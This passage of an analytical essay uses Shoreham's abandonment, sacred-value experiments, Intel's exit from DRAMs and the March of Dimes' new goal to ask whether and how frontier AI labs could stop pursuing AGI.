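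In *De-escalating Information Technology Projects*, Montealegre and Keil (2000) studied the troubled baggage system at Denver's airport and identified four phases in abandoning a failing project: recognising the problem, re-examining the current course of action, looking for an alternative and carrying out an exit. At Shoreham, outsiders pushed much of this process forward. They contested the plant for two decades, and the state created the body that would take it over.

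The federal regulator, the NRC, still granted Shoreham a full operating licence on 21 April 1989, less than eight weeks after LILCO had agreed not to use it. Aron's chapter on this episode in *Licensed to kill?* (1997) is titled "Dead on arrival". LIPA decommissioned the plant, in 1992–94 according to Davis, at a cost of about $181.5 million, which made the abandonment permanent.

### Was it irrational to continue?

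Shoreham cost $5 billion and never opened, but continuing to build it was not necessarily throwing good money after bad, because LILCO was a regulated monopoly. Such a company can normally recover the cost of a plant from its customers once the plant is in service. If it abandons the plant, regulators may let it recover only part of the cost. Finishing a plant may therefore let a utility recover money that would be sunk for an ordinary firm.

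Suppose LILCO has spent S on the plant and needs another C to finish it, and that p is the probability that the plant opens. The company recovers S + C if the plant opens and a fraction a of whatever it has spent if it does not.

- Stopping now brings in aS.
- Finishing brings in p(S + C) + (1 − p)a(S + C) − C on average.

As long as a is less than 1, finishing is better for the company whenever p is greater than C/(S + C). The fraction a drops out, so the company needs to know only how much of the total cost still lies ahead. For a plant that costs $5 billion in all:

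| Already spent | Chance of opening needed to justify finishing |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 80% |
| $2.5 billion | 50% |
| $4.5 billion | 10% |

This leaves out interest and any profit on running the plant. It also assumes regulators will let the company pass every dollar on to customers. If they disallowed wasteful costs, the company would need better odds to justify continuing. Still, it shows how a utility can have more reason to continue as its spending rises, without committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

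By this reckoning, LILCO's early decisions look ordinary. Its persistence after the county's vote in 1983 is also easier to defend than it first appears, because LILCO had already spent most of the money, so even a modest chance of a licence justified finishing the plant. LILCO did get the licence, but it underestimated the state's power to make it useless.

The decision to keep building is hardest to defend in the years just after Three Mile Island, when the accident had made a licence less certain and perhaps half the eventual cost was still to come. But the managers did not know the eventual cost. If they had spent $2.5 billion and believed that another $500 million would finish the plant, they needed only a 17% chance of opening it to justify continuing. When estimates of the remaining cost are always too low, spending more looks worthwhile each time.

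Promoters may deliberately make such estimates too low to get a project approved. Winch presents this theory, called strategic misrepresentation, as a rival to escalation of commitment. Its supporters cite a review of 258 transport projects that ran over budget by 28% on average, and argue that honest errors should include overestimates as well as underestimates. If they are right, the promoters expected the overrun, so only the people paying for the project are caught in an escalation. The plaintiffs who sued LILCO made a similar accusation, but the settlement does not establish that it was true.

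What was rational for LILCO may have been bad for its customers. The inequality leaves out the value of the plant's electricity. A company that can pass its costs on to customers may benefit from finishing a plant even if they would be better off without it.

The same test applies to the decision to close. By 1989 the plant was finished and ready to run, and the construction money was gone whether or not it opened. Davis regards the closure as the real mistake and blames "uneducated fear" and party politics. He might well be right if the only question had been the price of electricity from then on. The state's negotiators gave a different reason for closing the plant. Richard Kessel, who headed the state's consumer protection board, told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that a nuclear plant should not open where people could not get away from an accident. Whether closing Shoreham was wise depends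 on how likely and how bad such an accident would have been, not on the $5 billion already spent.

### How far one case can be trusted

Ross and Staw chose both Shoreham and Expo 86 because the projects had escalated. Two such cases cannot show how often projects escalate, or whether companies that stopped in time faced the same pressures. *Abandonments Of Unfinished Nuclear Power Plants*, a study of American utilities, describes a decade of "systematic and continuous" abandonments of large investments, driven mainly by rising construction costs. Those companies also had staff, contracts and reputations tied up in their reactors. Comparing them with LILCO would test the model better than studying Shoreham alone, although the study found it difficult to isolate the separate causes of rising costs.

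Another problem is that the same researchers devised the model and interpreted the case. In *Full-Cycle Micro-Organizational Behavior Research*, Chatman and Flynn (2005), who interviewed Staw, consider the case studies strong qualitative support for his sequence. They also explain that he turned to real projects partly because he could not reproduce in a laboratory the ties that form around a long project. But the model's four groups of causes are broad, and almost any project with 23 years of events would fit at least one of them.

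An AI lab with huge commitments to computing power could be similarly unable to stop without endangering the company, and LILCO's exit suggests that it might need outsiders who can both press it to stop and protect it from ruin. But LILCO had only one nuclear plant, which it couldn't move, and needed a regulator's licence before it could sell the plant's power, whereas the labs already earn money from each model while they build the next. LILCO could also go back to selling electricity from other sources, and New York had to make a deal with only one company, since no competitor was waiting to finish Shoreham.

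## Experiments on values people refuse to trade

New York got the Long Island Lighting Company to give up its nuclear plant partly by offering the company a way to recover financially. Such an offer works only on people who are willing to trade. Psychologists call something a "sacred value", or "protected value", if people say they would not exchange it for any amount of money or other ordinary goods. If AGI is sacred to the people who run a frontier lab, they will not seriously consider stopping, and a bigger incentive to stop could make them more determined to continue. Experiments on sacred values have covered children's lives, holy land and a national nuclear programme.

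### The hospital administrator

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse even to compare it with ordinary values. This describes what people profess, and they may choose differently in practice. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against a budget. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one child's life against another's.

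In their best-known experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver. In the tragic version, the hospital has one liver and an equally sick six-year-old needs it too. In the taboo version, Johnny's transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on better equipment and salaries to attract talented doctors. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he agonised over it for a long time. He then either saved Johnny or did not, which made eight versions.

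Participants rated Robert's decision and their feelings about it, and Tetlock and colleagues combined most of these ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7:

| | Taboo version (a life or $1 million) | Tragic version (one life or another) |
|---|---|---|
| Robert saved Johnny | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| Robert did not save Johnny | 5.41 | 3.81 |
| Robert decided quickly | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| Robert decided slowly | 4.48 | 3.18 |

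Participants thought better of Robert for taking his time when he had to choose between two boys, but worse of him for it when he had to choose between a boy and money. He provoked the most outrage (5.71) when he thought for a long time and kept the money, and the least (1.51) when he saved Johnny at once. Participants judged him more harshly for saving Johnny after long thought than for doing so immediately, although Johnny got his liver either way. According to Tetlock and colleagues, a person who seriously works out what a child's life is worth has already betrayed the value, whatever the answer. Participants' answers about whether Robert should lose his job and whether they would end a friendship with him followed a similar pattern.

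The experiment also measured "moral cleansing", the things people do to reaffirm a value after someone has threatened it. Participants said how willing they would be to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. They were more willing after reading the taboo version (4.88 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale), especially if Robert had thought about it for a long time (5.33). The story may have made them feel tainted, but Tetlock and colleagues accept that it may simply have persuaded them that hospitals needed more help.

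In the taboo version, Robert was arguably also choosing between Johnny and other, unnamed patients, since better equipment and better doctors save lives too. But participants reacted as if he were choosing between Johnny and money, which suggests that how a trade-off is described matters a good deal.

If a lab's staff held AGI sacred, a board that spent months considering whether to abandon it might lose their trust even if it decided to continue, and directors who expected this would avoid the discussion. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about Tetlock's research, describes a similar problem for politicians. The more openly a politician acknowledged the arguments on both sides of the abortion debate, the less their own side trusted them. The other side liked them hardly any better, and only people who were themselves ambivalent liked the candour.

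Communities also differ in what they hold sacred. Tetlock and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with politically active students. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged by the idea of selling votes, organs or adoption rights, while libertarians barely objected. There were only 12 libertarians, but the result makes it plausible that a lab could hold something sacred that outsiders see as a product.

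### Offering money for holy land

Most of the early experiments used American students and invented dilemmas. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed people with a great deal at stake: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises they read about. Ginges and colleagues classed 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and a large majority of the refugees as moral absolutists, because they said that no benefit to their people could ever justify the compromise.

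Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. All the deals would create two states. These are examples from the surveys of settlers and refugees:

| Version | Settlers | Refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel |
| Money added | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for a century | The United States and the European Union also pay Palestine $1 billion a year for a century |
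| Symbolic concession added | Palestinians also give up the right of return, which they hold sacred | Israel also gives up its claimed sacred right to the West Bank |

Adding money to the deal made it easier to accept for participants who opposed the compromise but were not absolutists, as an ordinary cost-benefit view predicts. Absolutists responded to the money with more anger and more support for violent opposition. In one of the settler experiments, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war, and absolutists still reacted worse to the deal that included it. This makes it harder to explain the result as simple disgust at a cash bribe. Ginges and colleagues think any added benefit draws attention to someone measuring a sacred value on an ordinary scale.

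The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that absolutist refugees would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack. They also cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by about three-quarters. Participants were no more confident that these deals would bring peace, so the concessions did not work by making the deals seem more practical. Ginges and colleagues had predicted that people would resist less if the other side also lost something sacred.

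The deals were hypothetical, and participants either were or weren't absolutists before the survey began, so it cannot show that holding a sacred value caused the backfire. But the backfire recurred in separate groups on both sides of the conflict. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which adds interviews with leaders to surveys of three groups in the same conflict, suggests several ways to get past such deadlocks.

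If AGI were sacred to the people at a lab, a buyout like the one New York offered the Long Island Lighting Company could make them more opposed to stopping. They might be more willing to stop if a rival gave up its own AGI project at the same time, because both sides would then lose something.

### A nuclear programme as a sacred value

People have fought over Jerusalem for many centuries, while AGI is a recent ambition and a technology. Iran's nuclear programme is a closer comparison. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, recruited 1,418 Iranians online, a little over half of them living in Iran. They asked how people felt about the country ending its development of nuclear energy, and offered four answers:

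- It definitely needs to happen.
- I do not object.
- It is acceptable only if the benefits are great enough.
- It should not happen, however great the benefits.

Fourteen percent chose the last answer, and Dehghani and colleagues counted them as holding nuclear energy sacred.

Each participant then considered a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy and hand their facilities to the United Nations. In one version, Iran would also receive $40 billion. In another, it would face further sanctions if it refused. Participants who held nuclear energy sacred approved of the deal less when it came with either the money or the threat, and expected it to make Iranians angrier. The extra terms made no difference to the other participants' responses. Dehghani and colleagues checked whether suspicion of the improved offer explained the result, and found that it did not. The drop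 in approval was only just significant on a lenient one-tailed test (p = .041), while the evidence on anger was stronger (p = .013).

In a parallel experiment, 579 people answered questions about nuclear weapons. Almost the same share, 13%, said Iran should never give them up, but money and sanctions did not backfire. Participants rated nuclear energy higher than weapons as a matter of national value, respect and religious duty, so energy may have been more deeply sacred. But only 75 people held weapons sacred, which may have been too few to detect a backfire. Dehghani and colleagues tested whether the pattern differed between the two experiments, and the difference did not reach statistical significance.

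The study shows that a technology can take on some properties of a sacred value within a few years. Iran's leaders had encouraged this by describing the programme as an inalienable right, and one minister compared the sanctions to a boycott of the Prophet Muhammad and his followers. People who held the programme sacred tended to be more religious and closer to the regime, and were more common inside Iran than abroad (15% against 10%). They may have absorbed what their leaders said or already agreed with it. The participants were volunteers, mostly men with degrees, so the 14% is not a reliable estimate for the whole country. As Dehghani and colleagues point out, a small minority can matter a great deal if it is close to power. In an AI lab, such a minority could include the founders.

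### How firmly people hold these values

People may claim that a value is absolute because they have not thought about it for long. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. In 57% of their answers, students called an action unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would justify the action. They thought of some for about half of these answers, but changed only 10% of them.

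In a later online experiment that offered more possible answers, the share of protected values fell only from 57% to 54%, which was not significant. In another, the share fell from 48% to 34% for issues on which participants had looked for counterexamples, but barely changed for other issues. Counterexamples therefore weaken some protected values, but most survive, and people do not seem to apply the lesson to other issues.

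Small probabilities made a bigger difference. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that had some chance of causing harm, such as fatal allergies or the extinction of a wild plant. The table shows how often participants approved the wheat when its benefits were certain.

| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
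|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Someone who gave a harm infinite weight would have to refuse in every row, because even a tiny chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. People with protected values were much more cautious than others, but they still responded to the odds. Some may have treated a very small chance as zero. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", though they say their results do not predict what people will actually do.

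People can also come to see the trade-off differently. *Attending to Moral Values* (Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues) describes an experiment in which Tetlock told opponents of a market in human organs that it would operate only where patients would otherwise die, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and protection from having to sell them. Of those who had held the ban sacred, 40% changed their minds. The choice was no longer simply between human dignity and money, because patients' lives were also at stake. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) concludes that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic, though most of the opponents in the organ-market experiment did not.

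The wording of a question can matter just as much. Iliev and colleagues report that when researchers asked whether it was less wrong for a bad act to happen once than twice, only 38% of people with protected values took the number of acts into account. When researchers asked instead whether it was worse for the act to happen twice than once, 84% did. People who sound indifferent to consequences may be responding to what the question draws their attention to.

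All this makes it risky to take "never, at any price" literally. But many of Baron and Leshner's participants were students answering questions they may not have considered before, about dolphins and rabbits, while the settlers had built their lives on the land. People who have spent a career on AGI may be more like the settlers, although many also pride themselves on thinking in probabilities, which might make them unusually willing to consider a trade.

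### Whether AGI is sacred inside the labs

The labs' founding texts offer evidence both for and against the view that they hold AGI sacred. OpenAI's mission is grander than the purpose of most companies, but its charter promises to assist a rival, so the company's own part in building AGI is open to trade, at least on paper. Anthropic's phrase "calculated bet" is not how people usually talk about something sacred. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI in terms of profit, which is stronger evidence against sacredness, because negotiators who held AGI sacred should have found that definition offensive.

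Accounts of life inside OpenAI suggest the opposite. In 2023 The Atlantic reported that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party and, at a leadership retreat, burned a wooden effigy representing an AI that did not share human aims. Many companies have odd rituals, and a chant doesn't show that anyone would refuse to stop if given a good reason. If these rituals did express sacred values, the effigy shows that safety was one of them.

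The behaviour of former staff is also ambiguous. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said that former staff could keep their shares.) His choice looks like the refusal of a taboo trade-off with real money at stake, but he was protecting his freedom to warn people about AGI.

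There are also simpler reasons for a lab to keep building. One is money, which would explain why Meta took up the goal years after it became rich from social media. Another is curiosity. In 2015 The New Yorker quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks then working at Google, as saying that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". And some people believe building AGI is the best option, because they expect great benefits or think someone less careful would otherwise build it.

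Someone with any of these motives would keep building, so we can't infer which one they have from their decision to continue or from the mood inside their company. Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can make decisions easier, because people who have ruled out a trade-off have nothing left to weigh. Staff who seem calm about continuing may have thought the matter through, or they may never have considered stopping.

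No published survey seems to have asked employees of frontier labs whether they would give up AGI, or at what price. Dehghani and colleagues' experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers would first offer staff the same four answers to a question about their company permanently abandoning AGI. Each person would then read a deal in which every frontier lab stops under reliable inspection, so that fear of a rival could not explain a refusal. Some would read only that, while others would read a version with one thing added. The motives predict different effects on approval:

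| Main motive | Staff also receive the full value of their shares | Staff also get well-funded work on another hard problem | Staff also see strong new evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is sacred | Falls | Stays the same or falls | Hardly changes |
| Money | Rises | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Curiosity | Hardly changes | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Sincere cost-benefit reasoning | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Rises |

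Real employees would have mixed motives, so the survey would measure how common each motive is. It would have to be large. If 14% of staff held AGI sacred, a sample of 500 would contain about 70 such people, roughly as many as in the inconclusive experiment on nuclear weapons. It would also have to be anonymous, because employees who expected managers to see their answers might exaggerate their loyalty.

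A second experiment could borrow Robert's dilemma. Some staff would read about a board that rejected a proposal to abandon AGI the afternoon it was made, and others about a board that rejected it after six months of study. If staff thought less of the board that took six months, they would be treating the question itself as taboo. Neither experiment would reveal much about the executives and directors who make the decision, because there are too few of them to survey statistically. But both would show how much resistance those leaders could expect from their staff.

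### When survival is the sacred value

Human survival can be sacred too. When Baron and Leshner asked students what to do when two protected values conflict, one of the most common answers was that human life must always prevail. Someone who holds survival sacred and sees AGI as a commercial product will regard any real risk of extinction as a taboo trade-off. To them, an executive who carefully estimates the chance of catastrophe and then continues building AGI may look like Robert after thinking at length about the million dollars.

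Labs often say that AGI will cure diseases, which puts lives on both sides of the decision to build it and makes the choice tragic instead of taboo. This framing helps them defend building AGI, but it could also make stopping easier to discuss, because people respect long deliberation over a tragic choice. OpenAI has said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, which at least ranks human control above the benefits of superintelligence.

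People with protected values also tend to judge harmful acts more severely than harmful failures to act. Baron and Leshner described a vaccine that would prevent 1,000 children from dying in an epidemic but would itself kill some children. In this and similar dilemmas, people with protected values accepted less harm from acting, even when doing nothing would cause more. Because building AGI is an act and not building it is an omission, someone with this tendency might oppose AGI even if it could be expected to save more lives than it put at risk. They might still be right to oppose it, since extinction would also end every future generation and nobody knows the odds. But people can decide to stop building AGI with as little reflection as they can decide to continue.

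Small probabilities can weaken this protection. If a lab's staff hold survival sacred but treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe as practically zero, they may approve one risky step after another. Over 100 such steps, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Baron and Leshner make the same point about any policy that people apply repeatedly. To protect survival, a lab would have to set a limit on total risk and count each new model's risk against it.

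## How Intel and the March of Dimes replaced their founding goals

People find it hard to drop a goal they treat as sacred, but organisations sometimes drop their founding goals. The chipmaker Intel stopped making the kind of memory chip it was known for. The charity now called the March of Dimes set out to defeat polio and turned to birth defects once a vaccine existed. Sociologists call it goal succession when a new goal replaces the founding one and the organisation survives. An AI lab would have to do something similar to give up AGI without closing.

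### Intel's first business

Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968 to put computer memory on silicon chips. Andrew Grove, who later ran the company, joined on the day it was incorporated. Computers then stored their working data in magnetic cores, and there was no market for semiconductor memory. Intel's third memory chip, the 1103, created one. The 1103 was a DRAM (dynamic random access memory), a chip that must keep refreshing its data to hold it. Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment*, a case study that quotes heavily from Grove's 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive*, puts Intel's early share of the memory chip market at practically 100%.

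Competitors soon appeared. The estimates in the Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor Memory Markets* (2013) cover all memory chips of the type known as MOS, which includes DRAMs:

| Year | Intel's sales | Whole market | Intel's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | $37 million | $157 million | 24% |
| 1974 | $84 million | $280 million | 30% |
| 1975 | $85 million | $295 million | 29% |
| 1976 | $110 million | $444 million | 25% |

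Intel's share of the DRAM market alone started higher and fell much further. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, puts it at over 80% in the 1970s and 2–3% by 1984. *Outliers*, a popular podcast, gives a drop from 83% to 1.3%.

Japanese companies took much of this business by making better chips more cheaply. When managers at Hewlett-Packard told Intel how good the Japanese chips were, Grove recalled, Intel's first reaction was to attack the data. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019), a history of Intel's factories, describes similar disbelief lower in the company. The manager of Intel's Tokyo office kept reporting that Japanese factories produced a higher proportion of working chips. "Nobody believed him, including me," Intel's head of component production said later. Opinion at Intel shifted only when its engineers began visiting Japanese plants in the autumn of 1983.

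### How the factories changed before the strategy

Intel already had another product, the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processing unit on a single chip. Robert Burgelman, a Stanford management scholar who taught a course with Grove, recounts in The Innovation Show's *Strategic Dissonance and Resource Allocation* (2025) that it began as a job for Busicom, a Japanese calculator company. Intel sold Busicom the rights for $60,000 and later got them back. For years managers regarded microprocessors as a sideshow. The memory developers had a new building in Oregon, while the microprocessor designers worked in a corner of an old production plant.

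*Fading Memories*, Burgelman's 1994 study of Intel, explains how a side business became the company's main one. Intel makes its chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and a factory can process only a limited number of them. The company's first finance director had introduced a rule that when capacity was short, it went to the products with the highest margin per wafer. The margin is the selling price minus the cost of manufacture.

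Some invented figures show how the rule worked. Suppose a wafer of memory chips costs $400 to make and sells for $1,000, while a wafer of microprocessors costs $700 and sells for $1,200. Memory earns $600 a wafer and microprocessors earn $500, so the planners favour memory. Japanese companies then cut their memory prices by 30% and Intel has to match them. A memory wafer now earns $300, so the planners shift production to microprocessors without having to decide what kind of company Intel should be.

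The DRAM managers saw what was happening and asked for a rule based on manufacturing cost, which in the example would have protected the $400 memory wafer against the $700 microprocessor wafer. Senior managers refused. By the time they decided to leave the DRAM business, Grove wrote, only one of Intel's eight plants still made memories. He must have meant DRAMs, because Intel also made EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data when the power is off.

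Research spending did not follow the same rule. According to Burgelman, Intel kept spending as much on research into DRAM as into microprocessors, partly because its DRAM engineers were the best it had at fitting more onto a chip. He and Grove called the growing gap between what the company said and what it did "strategic dissonance". Sales of logic chips, which include microprocessors, overtook memory sales in 1981 or 1982. Yet many top managers still thought of Intel as a DRAM company when its share of the DRAM market was down to 2 or 3 percent, according to a summary of Burgelman and Grove's work by Stanford GSB (1996).

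*Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, a simulation study based on Burgelman's theory, cites his view that the margin rule prevented escalation of commitment. This is plausible because in Staw's experiment, the people who had picked a failing division also had to decide whether to keep funding it. Intel's production planners, by contrast, had not founded a memory company, and they could move wafers to another product without admitting that anyone had made a mistake. Burgelman and Grove also recommended requiring managers to justify forgoing immediate profits for "strategic reasons."

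Lécuyer gives Intel's leaders more credit, writing that Moore and Grove backed a 1983 decision to reserve Intel's own plants for its most advanced and profitable chips and have Japanese companies make the oldest ones. The two versions are compatible if Moore and Grove approved each step towards higher margins without accepting where the steps led. Grove told the Los Angeles Times that leaders at such times "turn out to be followers" (*Fear and Go Far, Intel's Chief Executive Advises*).

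The rule probably made Intel's exit easier more than it caused it. Lécuyer notes that most American chip companies left the DRAM market in 1985, and they probably did not all allocate factory capacity as Intel did.

### Grove's question

Intel could afford to lose money on DRAMs while its other chips sold well, but in mid-1984 the whole market weakened. The figures below come from Lécuyer, Rumelt and Grove's own account.

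| Period | Intel's position |
|---|---|
| 1983 to mid-1984 | Demand exceeds capacity, and other chips cover the losses on DRAMs |
| 1984 as a whole | Sales of $1.62 billion, about 5% of them from DRAMs |
| 1985 | Earnings of one cent a share, with losses in the second half |
| 1986 | Sales of $1.26 billion and a loss of $173 million (Rumelt) or $200 million (Lécuyer) |
| 1987 | Return to profit |

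Intel's managers argued for a year. Some wanted to build a huge memory factory and compete directly with Japanese chipmakers, and others hoped to invent a memory chip that nobody could copy. In the middle of 1985, by Grove's account, he asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board fired them both. Moore answered without hesitation, "He would get us out of memories." Grove asked why they shouldn't walk out the door, come back in and do it themselves.

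They learned nothing new about the chip market from the question, and Moore's quick answer suggests that he already knew what Intel should do. But it let them look at the company as a newcomer would, with no past to defend and counting gains and losses only from today. It worked because an imaginary successor would have wanted a profitable Intel, as they did, and would have lacked only their attachment to memory chips.

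Grove published this story about ten years later, and it may be too neat. Lécuyer dates the decision to November 1984, when Moore and Grove chose not to put a newly developed DRAM into production. Burgelman's teaching case, *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005), also describes them as facing the choice at the end of 1984. If those dates are right, they had started to pull out more than six months before the conversation, which may have been when they admitted to themselves what they were doing.

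They then had to persuade everyone else. Grove wrote that Intel's staff held two beliefs "as strong as religious dogmas". One was that Intel had to develop its manufacturing technology on memory chips, because these were easier to test. The other was that customers would leave a supplier that didn't offer a full range of products. When Grove told managers at one site that he could imagine Intel without memories, "all hell broke loose". He eventually moved the head of the memory business to another job. He then let the new head finish research on a product that they both knew Intel would not sell.

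When Intel's sales staff finally told customers that the company was leaving the memory business, most had already found other suppliers. Some said, "It sure took you a long time." Intel could have learned this earlier by asking them. The dogma was a claim about what would happen to sales, so facts could refute it more easily than they could refute a belief that something is right whatever the consequences.

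Giving up DRAMs, its founding product, cost Intel little money because they were a small part of sales and consistently unprofitable. Japanese companies did more damage by cutting EPROM prices by 90% in nine months, and Intel kept making EPROMs. Intel could also move its DRAM developers to other work. Grove went to Oregon and welcomed them to microprocessors with a speech called "Welcome to the mainstream", and they soon took up the work eagerly. Factory workers did much worse, because Intel closed eight factories and laid off nearly 5,000 operators, more than a fifth of its workforce, to cut manufacturing costs.

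Grove called the three years from the slump to the return to profit "wasteful". Burgelman was less sure that a faster exit would have been better, because the company might not have been able to absorb a sudden change. He also acknowledged that Intel might just have been lucky, since its plants could switch from DRAMs to other chips fairly easily. His caution helps correct accounts of bold leadership, because before IBM chose an Intel microprocessor for its first personal computer, nobody could know how large that market would become.

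### The March of Dimes after the vaccine

In 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt, who could not walk unaided because of polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis (another name for polio). In its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, ordinary people sent in ten-cent coins. By 1954, according to PBS, the foundation was receiving nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were greater threats to public health. *Leads Dimes Drive*, a newspaper notice for that January's campaign, describes volunteers in 3,100 counties and a target of $75 million, part of it for testing a trial vaccine.

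The test succeeded, and the United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in April 1955. The foundation could have cared for its remaining patients and then closed. Instead, it turned to birth defects, premature births and infant mortality in 1958, as EBSCO's *March of Dimes begins* recounts. It officially took the name March of Dimes in 1979.

David Sills, a Columbia University researcher, published *The Volunteers*, his study of the March of Dimes, in 1957. The polio vaccine had arrived, but the charity had not yet adopted a new goal, so Sills wrote about goal succession without knowing how this case would end. Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the problem as what becomes of volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job. Sills found that many of the charity's volunteers had no personal connection with polio and had joined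 out of civic duty or because a friend had asked them. They valued the work and the company as well as the cause. Volunteers who knew how to run a collection in their town every January could run one for another disease.

That helps explain why the organisation outlived its purpose. It had local chapters, a famous campaign and a habit of giving that had taken twenty years to build, and it would have lost them all by closing. Its paid staff also had jobs to protect. These motives are hard to separate, because staying open benefited the staff and also gave the volunteers something useful to do.

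The change at Intel began in the factories and met resistance when leaders announced it, while the foundation's change came from headquarters. *Tells Of New Fields For The National Foundation Work*, a report in a Utah newspaper, describes how the president, Basil O'Connor, presented the new objectives to volunteer leaders by closed-circuit television. The officials of one county chapter came home enthusiastic. They were repeating what headquarters had just told them, so their remarks are weak evidence of what ordinary volunteers thought. But a new health goal would understandably meet less opposition than leaving memory chips did, because nobody had to admit defeat and helping sick babies was consistent with most people's reasons for joining.

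The March of Dimes has since changed its goal again, and now describes its purpose as the health of all mothers and babies. Each new goal has been broader than the last. It is hard to see how anyone could finish this one, since no single discovery could make it obsolete the way a vaccine did the first.

### The temperance union after Prohibition

Some organisations keep their goal after most of the public has turned against it. Delegates from 16 American states founded the Woman's Christian Temperance Union in 1874 to promote total abstinence and a legal ban on alcohol. The union got the ban in 1919 through a constitutional amendment and lost it when the country repealed Prohibition in 1933.

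Gusfield (1955), in *Social Structure and Moral Reform*, studied the union's journals and reports and interviewed its leaders. The union kept demanding abstinence after the repeal of Prohibition, although theories of social movements at the time suggested that such an organisation would adapt to its surroundings, perhaps by accepting moderate drinking. Before Prohibition, its members had presented temperance as a way to help the poor, but after repeal they became more indignant at respectable people who drank. Rollins (2005), who spent two years studying the union half a century later, found falling membership and weak finances, and described it as showing "persistence without performance".

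Intel and the temperance union both suffered a defeat, but only Intel changed. Its managers could compare products by the money they made, and they had a more profitable one available. The union's members judged it by whether it stood for abstinence, and repeal gave them no reason to think that alcohol had become less harmful. Members who changed their minds could leave, and as they did, the union would have been increasingly made up of people who would never give up the goal.

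The same sorting could happen in an AI lab. When employees who doubt that the company should build AGI resign, as Daniel Kokotajlo did from OpenAI, fewer people remain to raise objections. The lab may then look more united and be less able to reconsider its goal.

### From memory chips to AI models

Intel gave up DRAMs because it had lost the market, and the March of Dimes moved on from polio because it had succeeded. Neither stopped because its goal was dangerous. An AI lab that gave up AGI because of the risk would be abandoning unfinished work that was still making money. DuPont, which withdrew CFCs on evidence of harm, is a closer comparison.

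Intel's margin rule can move a company away from its founding goal, but only towards what earns more, so it would not necessarily help an AI lab reconsider its goal. Like Intel's wafer capacity, a lab's computing power is limited and can be used for different things. Suppose a unit of it earns 10 when it runs autonomous general agents and 6 when it runs narrower tools. A planner following Intel's rule will choose the agents, even if they also create an expected harm of 5 to outsiders, unless the lab has to pay for that harm.

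The rule also depended on Intel having two separate products, one declining as the other grew. A lab's products are harder to separate from its goal, because chatbots and coding agents run on the general models it trains on the way to AGI. Strong sales therefore look like a reason to continue. A lab would be in Intel's position if its specialised tools for medicine or engineering earned more than its general models and did not depend on them.

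Grove's question has a similar limit. A new chief executive would have no attachment to past decisions, but a board that wanted AGI would probably appoint someone who wanted it too. LILCO's new chairman still spent years seeking a licence for Shoreham. Deliberately bringing in new decision-makers may help if they also have a different stake in the answer.

The more encouraging lesson is that an organisation can sometimes use its existing resources for a new goal. Intel's plants could make other chips and the foundation's volunteers could raise money for other causes, whereas Shoreham could only be a nuclear plant. AI labs look more like Intel and the foundation, because their engineers could build specialised systems and their data centres could run them. But a lab with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's may be able to afford them only if general AI earns as much as the lab hopes.

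To tell whether a lab is changing course, outsiders should look at how it divides its computing power and staff. In a talk to management scholars, Grove (1998, *Keynote Transcript*) said that companies under pressure change what they do well before they change their stated strategy. A lab could therefore drift away from AGI without changing its mission statement, or drift towards more dangerous systems while still promising safety.

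Success could also lead a lab to a more ambitious goal. A lab that decided it had built AGI would still have thousands of skilled people and a great deal of computing power, and superintelligence would be the obvious next use for them. Meta raised its goal from AGI to superintelligence before it had built AGI.

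## How DuPont stopped making CFCs

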